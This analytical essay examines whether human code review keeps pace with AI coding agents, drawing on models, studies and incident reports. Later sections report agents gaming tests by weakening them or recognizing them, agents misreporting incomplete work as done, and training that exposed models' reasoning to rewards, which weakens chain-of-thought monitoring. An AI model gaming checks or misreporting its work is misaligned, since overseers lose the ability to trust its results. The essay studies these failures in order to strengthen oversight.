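### How reviewers could lose their skill

The main argument for expecting a loss of skill is Bainbridge's point that automation leaves plant operators with little practice for the rare emergencies they must handle, even though these demand the most skill. The more reliable the machine, the less practice they get. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would not have.

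Today's senior reviewers resemble that first generation. They learned to judge code by writing it and fixing their own mistakes, while someone who becomes a developer in 2027 may do little of either.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi took the argument further in August 2026, writing in a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues that current approaches to AI agents "do not support effective human oversight – they contribute to its degradation". On this view, overseeing an agent makes a person worse at overseeing it. That could happen in code review if most changes are sound, because reviewers would get hardly any practice at finding faults. Dissanayake's experiment hints at this, since participants seemed to lose their alertness after a single task with correct code.

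Reviewers differ somewhat from plant operators because reading code closely is itself a form of practice, and agents still make enough mistakes for reviewers to practice catching them. Skill would probably decline fastest among people who approve changes without reading them, so a lack of time for review could eventually erode reviewers' skill. The existing experiments can't confirm this. Shen and Tamkin, for example, tested people who had spent about half an hour with a new library, not reviewers who had supervised agents for years.

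### A model of the changes that escape review

Gholinejad presents a simple model of what happens when agents produce more changes than people can review. The model covers changes based on outdated knowledge, such as a pull request that follows a refund policy a clinic has since dropped.

Suppose agents make *r* changes a week, and each change relies on *k* pieces of project knowledge, such as past decisions or agreements with other teams. Each piece has a probability *s* of being stale, meaning that its source has changed since anyone last verified it. If the pieces go stale independently, all *k* are current with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The number of changes that rest on at least one stale piece is therefore

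*r*[1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ].

People can review at most *c* changes a week. They review everything if *r* is no larger than *c*, and otherwise they review a share *c*/*r*. The reviewed share is thus ρ = min(1, *c*/*r*). When someone reviews a change that rests on stale knowledge, they catch the problem with probability *d*. The chance that a person both reviews such a change and catches the problem is ρ*d*, so the number that escape each week is

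escape = *r*[1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ](1 − ρ*d*).

If *s* = 0.05, *k* = 5, *d* = 0.8 and *c* = 100, about 22.6% of all changes depend on something stale, since 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226.

| Changes per week | Share reviewed | Changes based on stale knowledge | Caught | Escaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100% | 22.6 | 18.1 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 50% | 45.2 | 18.1 | 27.1 |
| 400 | 25% | 90.5 | 18.1 | 72.4 |

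When output quadruples, the number of problems that reviewers miss rises sixteenfold, because they still catch only 18. Beyond 100 changes a week, 22.6% of additional changes add a missed problem, the same rate as with no review.

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real project. A change based on stale knowledge can still be correct, so at most 72 wrong changes escape in this way.

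With these values, keeping records current helps more than adding reviewers. At 400 changes a week, doubling review capacity to 200 would still let 54 changes escape. Reducing the share of stale knowledge from 5% to 1% would cut the number to 16.

The model holds *d* fixed, which is a serious simplification because losing skill or knowledge of the code would reduce *d*. Suppose *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. At 100 changes a week, escapes triple from 4.5 to 13.6. At 400, they rise only from 72 to 81 because people review just a quarter of the changes. A loss of skill therefore raises escapes by the largest proportion in teams that still review every change.

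Reviewers could also respond to the extra volume by skimming. If they look at all 400 changes but catch only 20% of the problems, 72 faulty changes escape, the same number as when they read a quarter of the changes properly. The share of changes with a human approval would be 100% in the first case and 25% in the second, so it is not a reliable way to tell whether review is keeping up.

A final assumption of the model is that the team merges changes nobody has read. A company can instead hold changes until someone has read them. Gholinejad acknowledges that a project could limit its agents to the pace of its reviewers, but would lose the additional speed.

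### Companies where changes wait longer

Many companies seem to have accepted some of this downside. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers companies that use Jellyfish, an analytics platform for engineering teams. These companies adopted coding agents at different times, so the two Harvard economists could compare changes at companies after adoption with changes over the same months at companies that had not yet adopted agents. This method, called difference-in-differences, isolates the effect of agents if both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton consider this assumption plausible because adoption dates depended partly on how long security checks and legal approval took.

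The August 2026 version of their working paper covered 718 firms, with data up to March. It found that agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, while review times increased and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the new estimates, which cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms:

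| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

This is the best evidence that human review keeps up as the volume of code grows. If reviewers had approved changes without checking them, approval should have become faster and comments rarer. Woodruff had claimed earlier the same week that most teams end up rubber-stamping AI-written code, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

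The firms also appear to have shifted labor from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so review kept up almost exactly when measured by labor per line.

The other measures are harder to interpret. The 56% increase in approval time could come from pull requests waiting in a queue, and Woodruff reports that the wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%. Even after a reviewer starts, the number of days until approval doesn't show how long they spent reading. More comments could mean more careful reviewers or worse code, since in Chen and Stratton's model AI can change the quality of code as well as the speed of writing it.

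AI may also have written some of the additional comments. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools and that people still did most of the reviewing and commenting, but doesn't say whether the 38.6% increase counts only human comments. If AI wrote none of the comments before adoption and 28% of them afterward, the number of human comments per change would not have risen.

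The number of bug reports stayed flat even though the firms produced much more code, which is reassuring. But in a count of reports from Jira, a program for tracking tasks and bugs, a misaligned button counts as much as a lost payment. The study also has no data on production incidents. Woodruff adds that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

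### Open-source projects where comments became sparser

Bodkin and colleagues found nearly the opposite in public code. They compared activity in 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI between two periods, the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, and October 2025 to June 2026. They counted the comments that human reviewers left on specific lines of code in merged pull requests that a person had reviewed.

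In early 2024, reviewers made 3.96 such comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they made 1.82 (46% of the earlier rate) on pull requests with no detectable AI involvement and 1.44 (36%) on those with detectable involvement. People still reviewed close to 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. As in the skimming example, the share reviewed hardly changed while the measure of attention fell by more than half.

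Humans reviewed a smaller share of the other pull requests. In June 2026, they reviewed 71% of those with traceable AI use. For accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, the share reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20%. In repositories active throughout the study, the share for these accounts fell less, to around 40%. Bodkin and colleagues did not establish how much these accounts used AI.

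Larger pull requests account for much of the drop in comments per line. Based on the monthly counts that Bodkin and colleagues published, the average reviewed pull request without a trace of AI grew from 366 to 603 lines, while the average number of comments fell from 1.45 to 1.10. If reviewers had kept making 1.45 comments per pull request, the rate per thousand lines would still have fallen to 61% of its early level. Growth in size therefore explains roughly two-thirds of the decline, and the 24% drop in comments per pull request explains the rest.

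Pull requests with traceable AI use were 28% longer than other pull requests but got about as many comments, 1.11 on average. Reviewers in these projects seem to make about one comment per pull request, whether it has 600 lines or nearly 800.

Comments per line could fall even if people read just as carefully. The line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers can reasonably skip. The comment counts also exclude comments by AI reviewers. If an AI has already pointed out the obvious faults, a person who reads just as closely will have less to add. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention, which seems fair.

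### Can both findings be right?

The two studies disagree partly because one counts comments per change and the other per line, but they still disagree when the figures are converted to the same units. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, lines rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%. The table gives approximate changes for both groups. For Bodkin and colleagues, it uses the pull requests with no trace of AI.

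| | Chen and Stratton | Bodkin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines per pull request | +6% | +65% |
| Comments per pull request | +39% | −24% |
| Comments per thousand lines | +31% | −54% |

Comments became more frequent in one study and less frequent in the other, whichever unit one uses.

A more promising explanation is that the studies make different comparisons. Bodkin and colleagues compare open-source data from 2026 with data from 2024. Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted agents with firms that had not, which removes any trend that affected both groups. If reviewers everywhere were commenting less, the open-source data would show the full decline, but the estimates for firms would show none of it.

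Some evidence suggests that reviews are becoming less thorough for reasons other than agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Awan attributes this to wider shifts in software development, and found that agents were associated with longer pull request descriptions and somewhat better testing. The open-source data fit this explanation. By October 2025, comments per thousand lines had already fallen by 28% on pull requests with no trace of AI, and only about 3% of pull requests that quarter showed any trace of it.

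However, the trend would have to be very large to explain the whole difference. Suppose comments per pull request at the firms also fell by 24%, even though agents raised them 38.6% above what they would otherwise have been. Without agents, comments would have had to fall by 45%. A decline that large is possible but hard to believe, so the general trend probably explains only part of the gap.

AI may still have contributed to this general trend. Developers in repositories without visible agents may have pasted in code from a chatbot or used an agent that left no trace, and AI review tools spread over the same period. If so, a comparison that subtracts the common trend would also subtract some of AI's effect on review.

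*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

Over this period, the share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If the earlier shares apply to early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests at that time had no human reviewer. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer.

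Reviewers were working harder, though. On the same assumption, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Gholinejad's model has a fixed review capacity, but here capacity grew and still didn't keep up with the volume of code.

He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. After the target was announced, people made about 9% more comments on the AI-written requests and took about 20% longer to merge them after the first human review. Within a given month, people therefore seem to scrutinize AI-written code more closely, as Chen and Stratton found, even though human review overall seems to have become less thorough over time, as Bodkin and colleagues found.

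The average number of human comments per pull request can rise even as a smaller share of pull requests gets a written human review. This happened at this company after the announcement. Discussion seems to have concentrated on fewer changes, and some of the comments may also be developers' replies to AI reviewers. Chen and Stratton's 38.6% increase is an average too, so by itself it can't rule out that more changes at their firms got no comments.

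The organizations also had different options and incentives. A company can tell engineers to code less and review more, but an open-source project often depends on whoever is willing to review. The company that He and colleagues studied judged progress by the number of merged pull requests, which gave people a reason to approve them quickly. Its reverts and follow-up fixes stayed flat, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

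The results could also depend on when the data were collected. For firms that adopted agents recently, Chen and Stratton's estimates cover only the first few months of use, and these firms may read code more carefully at first and hand more of the review to AI reviewers later. Bodkin's data end in June 2026, before much of the growth that Rojas describes.

On balance, adopting agents seems to create more work for reviewers, and many companies respond by giving them more time. But in open-source AI projects, the attention people give each line of code has probably fallen over the past two years, and human review has clearly declined at one company that pushed hard for more output. These findings are compatible, but the general decline in commenting that would connect them is only partly documented.

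### How many people know each part

Hiring more reviewers would not quickly solve the problem, because people mostly review code they already know. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews at the firms in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, and concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each piece of the system. In Gholinejad's terms, doubling the staff might not double *c* for a long time, and the newcomers' *d* would be low at first.

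Agents could reduce the number of people who know the code even if reviewers read every line. When the clinic's developers wrote code by hand, both the author and the reviewer came to know each change. If an agent writes the change and one developer approves it, at most one person knows it. If that developer left, nobody could review the next change with any knowledge of the last one.

Evidence that human review is falling behind is thin. He et al. cite a finding by Xu et al. that AI-assisted work concentrates maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. At the company He et al. studied, adopting AI raised each developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Agents were therefore adding code fastest in the repositories that people had had the least time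 to learn. The company's codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines in just over two years.

None of these studies counted how many people could explain each part of a system. The share of reviews done by people familiar with the code can't substitute for that count, because it would stay at 82.8% even if the same few experts did more and more of the reviewing, and wouldn't fall until one of them resigned.

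### The pressure to weaken review

Companies buy agents to get more software, and slow review reduces what they gain. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 and compared how much successive generations of AI tools increased the code they wrote and the software they released. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language summary, *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. Autocomplete tools increased lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

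Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for scarce human effort. To see what this implies, let *A* be the amount of AI effort and *H* the amount of human effort, and suppose that both matter equally. The standard formula for output *Y* with this elasticity is

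*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and no increase in *A* can raise it by more than 26%, because human effort stays the same. The equal weights are an assumption, but with an elasticity this low, output would have a ceiling under any fixed weights.

The small increase in releases could have causes other than reviewers holding back bad code. Testing and deployment also take human time, teams may put more changes into each release, and much of the extra code may not be worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, so part of the bottleneck may be a shortage of software people want.

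A manager could still conclude from these numbers that reviewers are the problem. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years under two assumptions. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The forecast depends heavily on the model, and five years is a long time in this field, but the difference shows how strong the incentive to speed up review could become.

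Woodruff points out that a company can shorten approval times by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by letting more of them through without anyone understanding them, and that both look the same on a dashboard. Meta's RADAR approves some changes automatically after estimating their risk, which is more careful than loosening the rules for everything. But any company that sets a target for approval time without also measuring what reviewers catch encourages them to approve changes without examining them.

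### Data that would settle the question

The easiest next step would be for each group of researchers to use the other's measure. Chen and Stratton could report human comments per thousand lines, the share of changes with no human comment, and how both changed over time at firms that had not adopted agents. Bodkin and colleagues could compare repositories before and after their first agent-written pull request with repositories that had none. If human comments per line fell at the firms as well, the general trend would explain much of the disagreement. If they rose, there would be a real difference between the trends at companies and in open-source projects.

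Review comments are a poor measure of attention. A better study would also use review software's records of how long each reviewer had a change open and which files they viewed, along with the number of lines in the change. These records are imperfect because people leave changes open while doing other things, and they would become less reliable if managers used them to judge performance.

Planting known faults would measure what matters most, which is whether reviewers still catch them. A company could insert realistic faults into a small random sample of changes, record whether a human reviewer noticed, and remove them before release. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the catch rate, the number of planted faults needed in each period is roughly

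*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²,

where *p* is the average catch rate across the two periods and δ is the change. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 400 faults in each period. A fall from 60% to 40% would take only 100. A large company could plant that many in a year, while a small one would have to pool its results with others.

To find out why reviewers were catching fewer faults, the company would need to repeat the test with the same people over several years. It could give some of them plenty of time and use code that was equally unfamiliar to all of them. If they caught fewer faults only when rushed, they would need more time. If they did well on unfamiliar code with unlimited time but badly in their daily work, even when they weren't rushed, they probably no longer knew their own system, which comprehension audits could check directly. If they got worse on unfamiliar code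 even with unlimited time, that would be the first good evidence that they were losing their skill at reviewing.

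## Does lost understanding cause failures that tests and automated review miss?

A reviewer who no longer understands the code will catch fewer faults, but this does little harm if tests, agents or users catch the missed ones soon afterward. Lost understanding causes a failure only when a fault gets through or takes longer to repair because nobody understands the code, and no other check makes up for it.

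Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to the clinic's booking system and 100 of them have a fault. Developers who understand the system would catch 50 of these faults, and developers who don't would catch 20, so the loss of understanding lets 30 more faults past the developers. If tests and reviewing agents catch 27 of those 30, three more faults reach patients, but if they miss the same faults as the developers, all 30 reach patients.

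To show that lost understanding caused a real failure, an investigator would need to know how well people understood the code when they approved it. Asking them afterward doesn't work, because people learn code quickly while repairing it. The investigator would also need the test results and agent reviews for the faulty change, and a comparison with similar code that people did understand, since they ship faults in that too. For a slow repair, the investigator would need to compare the repair time with how long someone who knew the code would have taken using the same agents. No published study appears to have collected all of this.

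### When agents build on agents' code

The best controlled evidence concerns what happens after code has passed its tests. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agents do worse when they build on code that an agent wrote. They turned existing benchmark tasks into two-step tasks:

1. They took the human-written code from before a known issue was fixed and emptied the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs.
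2. An agent rewrote the functions. Patel and colleagues kept the result only if it passed the tests of existing behavior and still failed the tests for the unresolved issue.
3. The same model then tried to resolve the issue twice, starting once from the human code and once from its own. The benchmark's tests determined whether it succeeded.

The study used four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 1,377 tasks. The main comparison covers the 406 tasks for which all four models produced an acceptable rewrite. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the models started from agent code instead of human code.

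| Second task | Number of tasks | Average change | Range across the four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing a bug | 210 | −4.1 | −7.6 to +0.5 |
| Adding a feature | 104 | −6.3 | −15.4 to −2.9 |
| Refactoring | 70 | −8.2 | −15.7 to +2.9 |
| Adding a feature and refactoring | 22 | −6.8 | −18.2 to 0 |

Across all 406 tasks, the models succeeded about 51% of the time on human code and 46% on agent code. The largest drop on any benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from professional codebases.

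Each model tried each task only once from each starting point, so luck decided some of the results, but luck should affect both starting points equally. In 454 cases, a model succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. The model succeeded from the human code in 64.3% of these cases, which is too far from an even split to be chance.

The agent's rewrites sometimes changed how the code handled bad input or errors. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty value. With such a change, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92), even though the change had passed all the tests in the first step. Standard measures of the rewritten code's length and complexity did not predict which starting point would do better. These changes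 explain only part of the gap, since a language model that examined individual failures traced just 20.6% of them to a change of this kind.

The human code may have had an unfair advantage. Developers wrote the benchmark's tests for the original project, so an agent could fail them by building on a reasonable choice that differed from the original. The models may also have seen the original code in training, since much of it is public.

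Even allowing for this, the study supports Naur's point that two versions of a program can both work while one is harder to change. It doesn't show that human understanding would have helped, because agents did all the follow-on work. Patel and colleagues didn't test people building on agent code, which would have required recruiting too many developers. The models are also more than a generation old, and newer ones may work better with either kind of code.

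### A healthcare platform its operator could not have written

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe an operator who was responsible for code she never understood at all. She had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, covering scheduling, payroll and support for note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla used two interviews and six months of project records to reconstruct how she supervised the work.

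The operator approved an approach before an agent implemented it. The project's tests then ran, and a second agent, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed the change. The operator tried the result in staging, a private copy of the system, and nothing reached production without her approval. The agents had no access to production data.

Staging worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. She also said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she arranged for the failure it was meant to detect to be recreated, then confirmed that the test failed. When she found a real fault, she asked the agent to look for similar ones elsewhere, and a new test was added where appropriate.

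Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items in those references. This is impressive for someone without training, but it measures which subjects the checks addressed, not whether the platform was secure. The paper doesn't count how many faults each kind of check caught.

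The clearest failures involved things the operator couldn't see:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks didn't run and 76 of the other 80 passed, such a report would show 95%, although only 76 of the 100 checks had passed.
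- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

Each time, the code that failed was part of the system for checking other code. Adding another monitor would not have solved the problem by itself, because somebody would have had to know what that monitor observed, whether it had run, and what it could do without permission. This is much less to learn than the whole codebase, and the operator learned a good deal of it. The case therefore gives some support to the second position, that people can shift from understanding the code to understanding the system at a higher level, though she learned partly from failures in a system already in use.

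The study is weaker evidence that lack of understanding caused the failures. Experienced engineers also build monitors that check the wrong thing, and the study doesn't compare the platform with one that engineers built. The reviewing agents ran on the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. Ferris and Bonilla also warn that the operator, who helped create both the platform and its safeguards, may have judged them too favorably.

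### Incidents with a published explanation

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is one of the most detailed company accounts. On March 26, 2026, the company shipped a change to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The change was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier actions.

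The faulty change got past multiple human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

This looks like the failure the first position predicts, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account who or what wrote the change, or how well the reviewers understood it. An agent may well have written it, since Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that AI generated most of its code. But Anthropic gives other reasons for the delay. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most command-line sessions.

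Anthropic later had its AI reviewer re-examine the faulty pull requests. With access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. A person who knew how those repositories worked together might also have found it, but a more capable agent with more context was enough. This is some evidence for the third position. However, the pull requests were already known to be faulty, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound ones.

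Accounts of outages in Amazon's online store conflict. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that this reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, the incident is an example of the stale knowledge in Gholinejad's model rather than of code that nobody understood.

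*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes a failure that AI-written code clearly caused. While moving code from one file to another, a language model changed "break" to "continue", which created an infinite loop that crashed the system. Someone who understood the code perfectly could have missed the change, because people expect moved code to stay the same and rarely compare it word by word. The failure may therefore have resulted more from inattention than from a lack of understanding.

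None of these accounts establishes that people's failure to understand agent-written code caused or prolonged an incident. This is at most weak evidence that such incidents don't happen, because companies publish few detailed accounts and have little reason to admit that nobody understood a system.

Faults can also go unnoticed for months when agents aren't involved. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes the bug behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026. Microsoft introduced it in July, in a fix to the servers that sit in front of Microsoft 365, and it was in production for more than three months before causing trouble. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Any estimate of the harm from lost understanding has to subtract the failures that would have happened anyway.

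Managers seem to believe that lost understanding and failures are connected. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, 81% of whom said their organization had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. According to the survey, 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes that a research firm ran the survey for Undo, a debugging company that benefits if customers worry about this. The answers are opinions. Nobody tested the engineers' understanding or traced the incidents, so the survey can't show that the poorly understood code was the code that failed.

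### Whether repairs take longer

Even if people understand less, agents might diagnose faults quickly enough to speed up repairs. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, an Amazon coding product. An agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call only had to read it and decide what to do.

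This is one example that a vendor chose, but few engineers could do the same at that hour, even on a system they knew well. The diagnosis was not quite complete, though. It narrowed the cause of the stalling responses to either a bug or a change in capacity, and the engineer still had to choose between fixing the bug and escalating.

Palcuie (2026), writing as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude is superhuman at reading logs but still struggles to tell causes from correlations. If so, human understanding should matter most when several things have changed at once, as they had when Anthropic was looking for its session bug. The Undo survey found that engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, but without figures for similar teams before agents, this doesn't show that repairs have become slower. The evidence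 still lacks a comparison of repair times for code that people understood and code that they didn't, with agents available for both.

### Faults that nobody notices in use

All the incidents so far were noticed because something visibly went wrong. A patient who gets the wrong refund will complain, and the clinic can then correct the rule, even if none of its developers understood it. Other faults leave the software looking normal. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia University, draws on hundreds of failures in more than 15 applications. It attributes hidden bugs and silent failures partly to users describing what they see on the screen while agents work on the code.

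An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test or writing code that recognizes it, which hides the fault without fixing it. AI laboratories measure how often models cheat by giving them coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of these problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Most real tasks have an honest solution, so cheating is probably much rarer in ordinary work. But anyone who looked only at the test results would have counted each of these cheats as a success.

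Agents can report incomplete work as complete. Yang and colleagues often found false claims in agents' reports, and OpenAI has seen its newest models omit obstacles from theirs. If an agent leaves out a backup and says it is finished, the software works as before until somebody needs the backup. The tests also pass, unless someone wrote one for the backup.

**Mistakes built into a later model.** Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that Anthropic disclosed. The CoT, or chain of thought, is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, so they try not to reward or penalize its contents. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good and leave out its real reasons.

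An error let the system that assigned rewards see the model's reasoning in around 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate error exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes. The models still worked, and users could not have told from their answers that anything was wrong. The main harm is that the models' reasoning is now less reliable evidence of what they intend. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on that evidence when it assessed the models' risks.

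Nobody has attributed the error to AI-written code. Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building training environments separately and that no one was responsible for keeping the reasoning hidden in all of them. If that's right, the laboratory lacked an overall understanding of its training process, regardless of who wrote the code. Agents could make such gaps more common by building more environments, faster.

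Bug counts are poor evidence about faults like these. Chen and Stratton's finding that bug reports did not rise significantly, and the low rate of incidents under Meta's RADAR, both depend on somebody noticing a problem. Suppose that hidden faults come to light at a constant rate, after an average of *T* months. The share that people have noticed after *t* months is then

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

If *T* is 36 months, people notice about 8% of the faults in the first three months. A company that normally gets 100 bug reports a quarter could add 50 such faults and see only about four more reports, which is well within the normal variation between quarters. A fault that users never notice, like the exposed reasoning, may not add any reports.

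Hidden faults can be easy to find once somebody looks. Redwood Research suggests taking a sample of training episodes, changing only the reasoning in each, and checking whether the reward changes. It also thinks inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward system would probably have revealed the error. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the earlier error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, the chance is less than 1%.

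Neither check requires reading all the code, but both require someone who knows that the reward system should not see the reasoning and suspects that it might. Formal proofs have the same limit, since they cover only properties that somebody thought to state. For hidden faults, knowing what to check may be the most valuable part of human understanding. A team could keep this knowledge without reading most of its code, but it would probably need to know how the main parts of the system affect one another.

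### Tracing defects back to their review

Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep the records needed to study this directly. In what they call an oversight effectiveness retrospective, a company would take random samples of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of monitored training runs. For each item it would record:

- whether a person reviewed it, and how
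- how much AI helped with the review
- what defects it had, and how severe they were
- whether someone found them during review, before production or afterward.

The company would then report, by severity, the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find. If AI-generated work had more defects despite the same level of review, it would need more oversight than before. If closely read work had as many serious defects as skimmed work, close reading would be adding little.

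Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend to companies. People and agents often write parts of the same change, so a company would have to track which parts came from AI. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis. Companies may also be reluctant to publish results that expose weak oversight.

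The proposal records what kind of review each item got, but not whether the reviewer understood the item. A company could measure understanding by giving the people responsible a short comprehension audit when they approve the work, before anyone knows whether it has a defect.

Simply comparing defect rates could still be misleading, because difficult code is both harder to understand and more likely to be faulty. In this hypothetical example, understanding has no effect on defects at all:

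| | Easy components | Hard components | Total defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect rate | 1% | 6% | |
| 1,000 components that people understand | 800, with 8 defects | 200, with 12 defects | 20 (2%) |
| 1,000 components that nobody understands | 200, with 2 defects | 800, with 48 defects | 50 (5%) |

The components that nobody understands have two and a half times as many defects, but only because more of them are hard.

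An experiment would avoid this. The company would choose agent-written components at random and have the responsible developers study each one until they could pass the audit. For another random set of components, developers would spend the same number of hours adding tests and running more agent reviews. The comparison would show whether understanding a component helps developers catch anything that the same effort on other checks would miss.

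By the same rule of thumb as for planted faults, the company would need about 1,160 components in each group to detect a fall in the share of defective components from 4% to 2%. To detect a fall in serious incidents from one per 1,000 components to one per 2,000, it would need about 48,000 in each group. That is far too many to audit, so the company would have to count smaller defects as well.

The study would also have to look for defects that nobody had reported. Independent experts could closely examine a random sample of components from both groups, without knowing which ones the developers had studied. Chan and colleagues separately suggest telling an AI to sabotage work in a realistic test environment and recording how often the company's checks catch the sabotage. The company knows how many faults exist in that test, so it can count the ones that everybody missed.

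If the components that developers had studied contained fewer hidden faults, developers who understood the code would be catching faults that more tests and more agents missed. If both groups of components had the same number of faults but developers repaired the studied ones faster, companies would mainly need people who understand the systems where a long outage does the most harm. If neither faults nor repair times differed, it would be hard to justify stopping work until people can explain the code.
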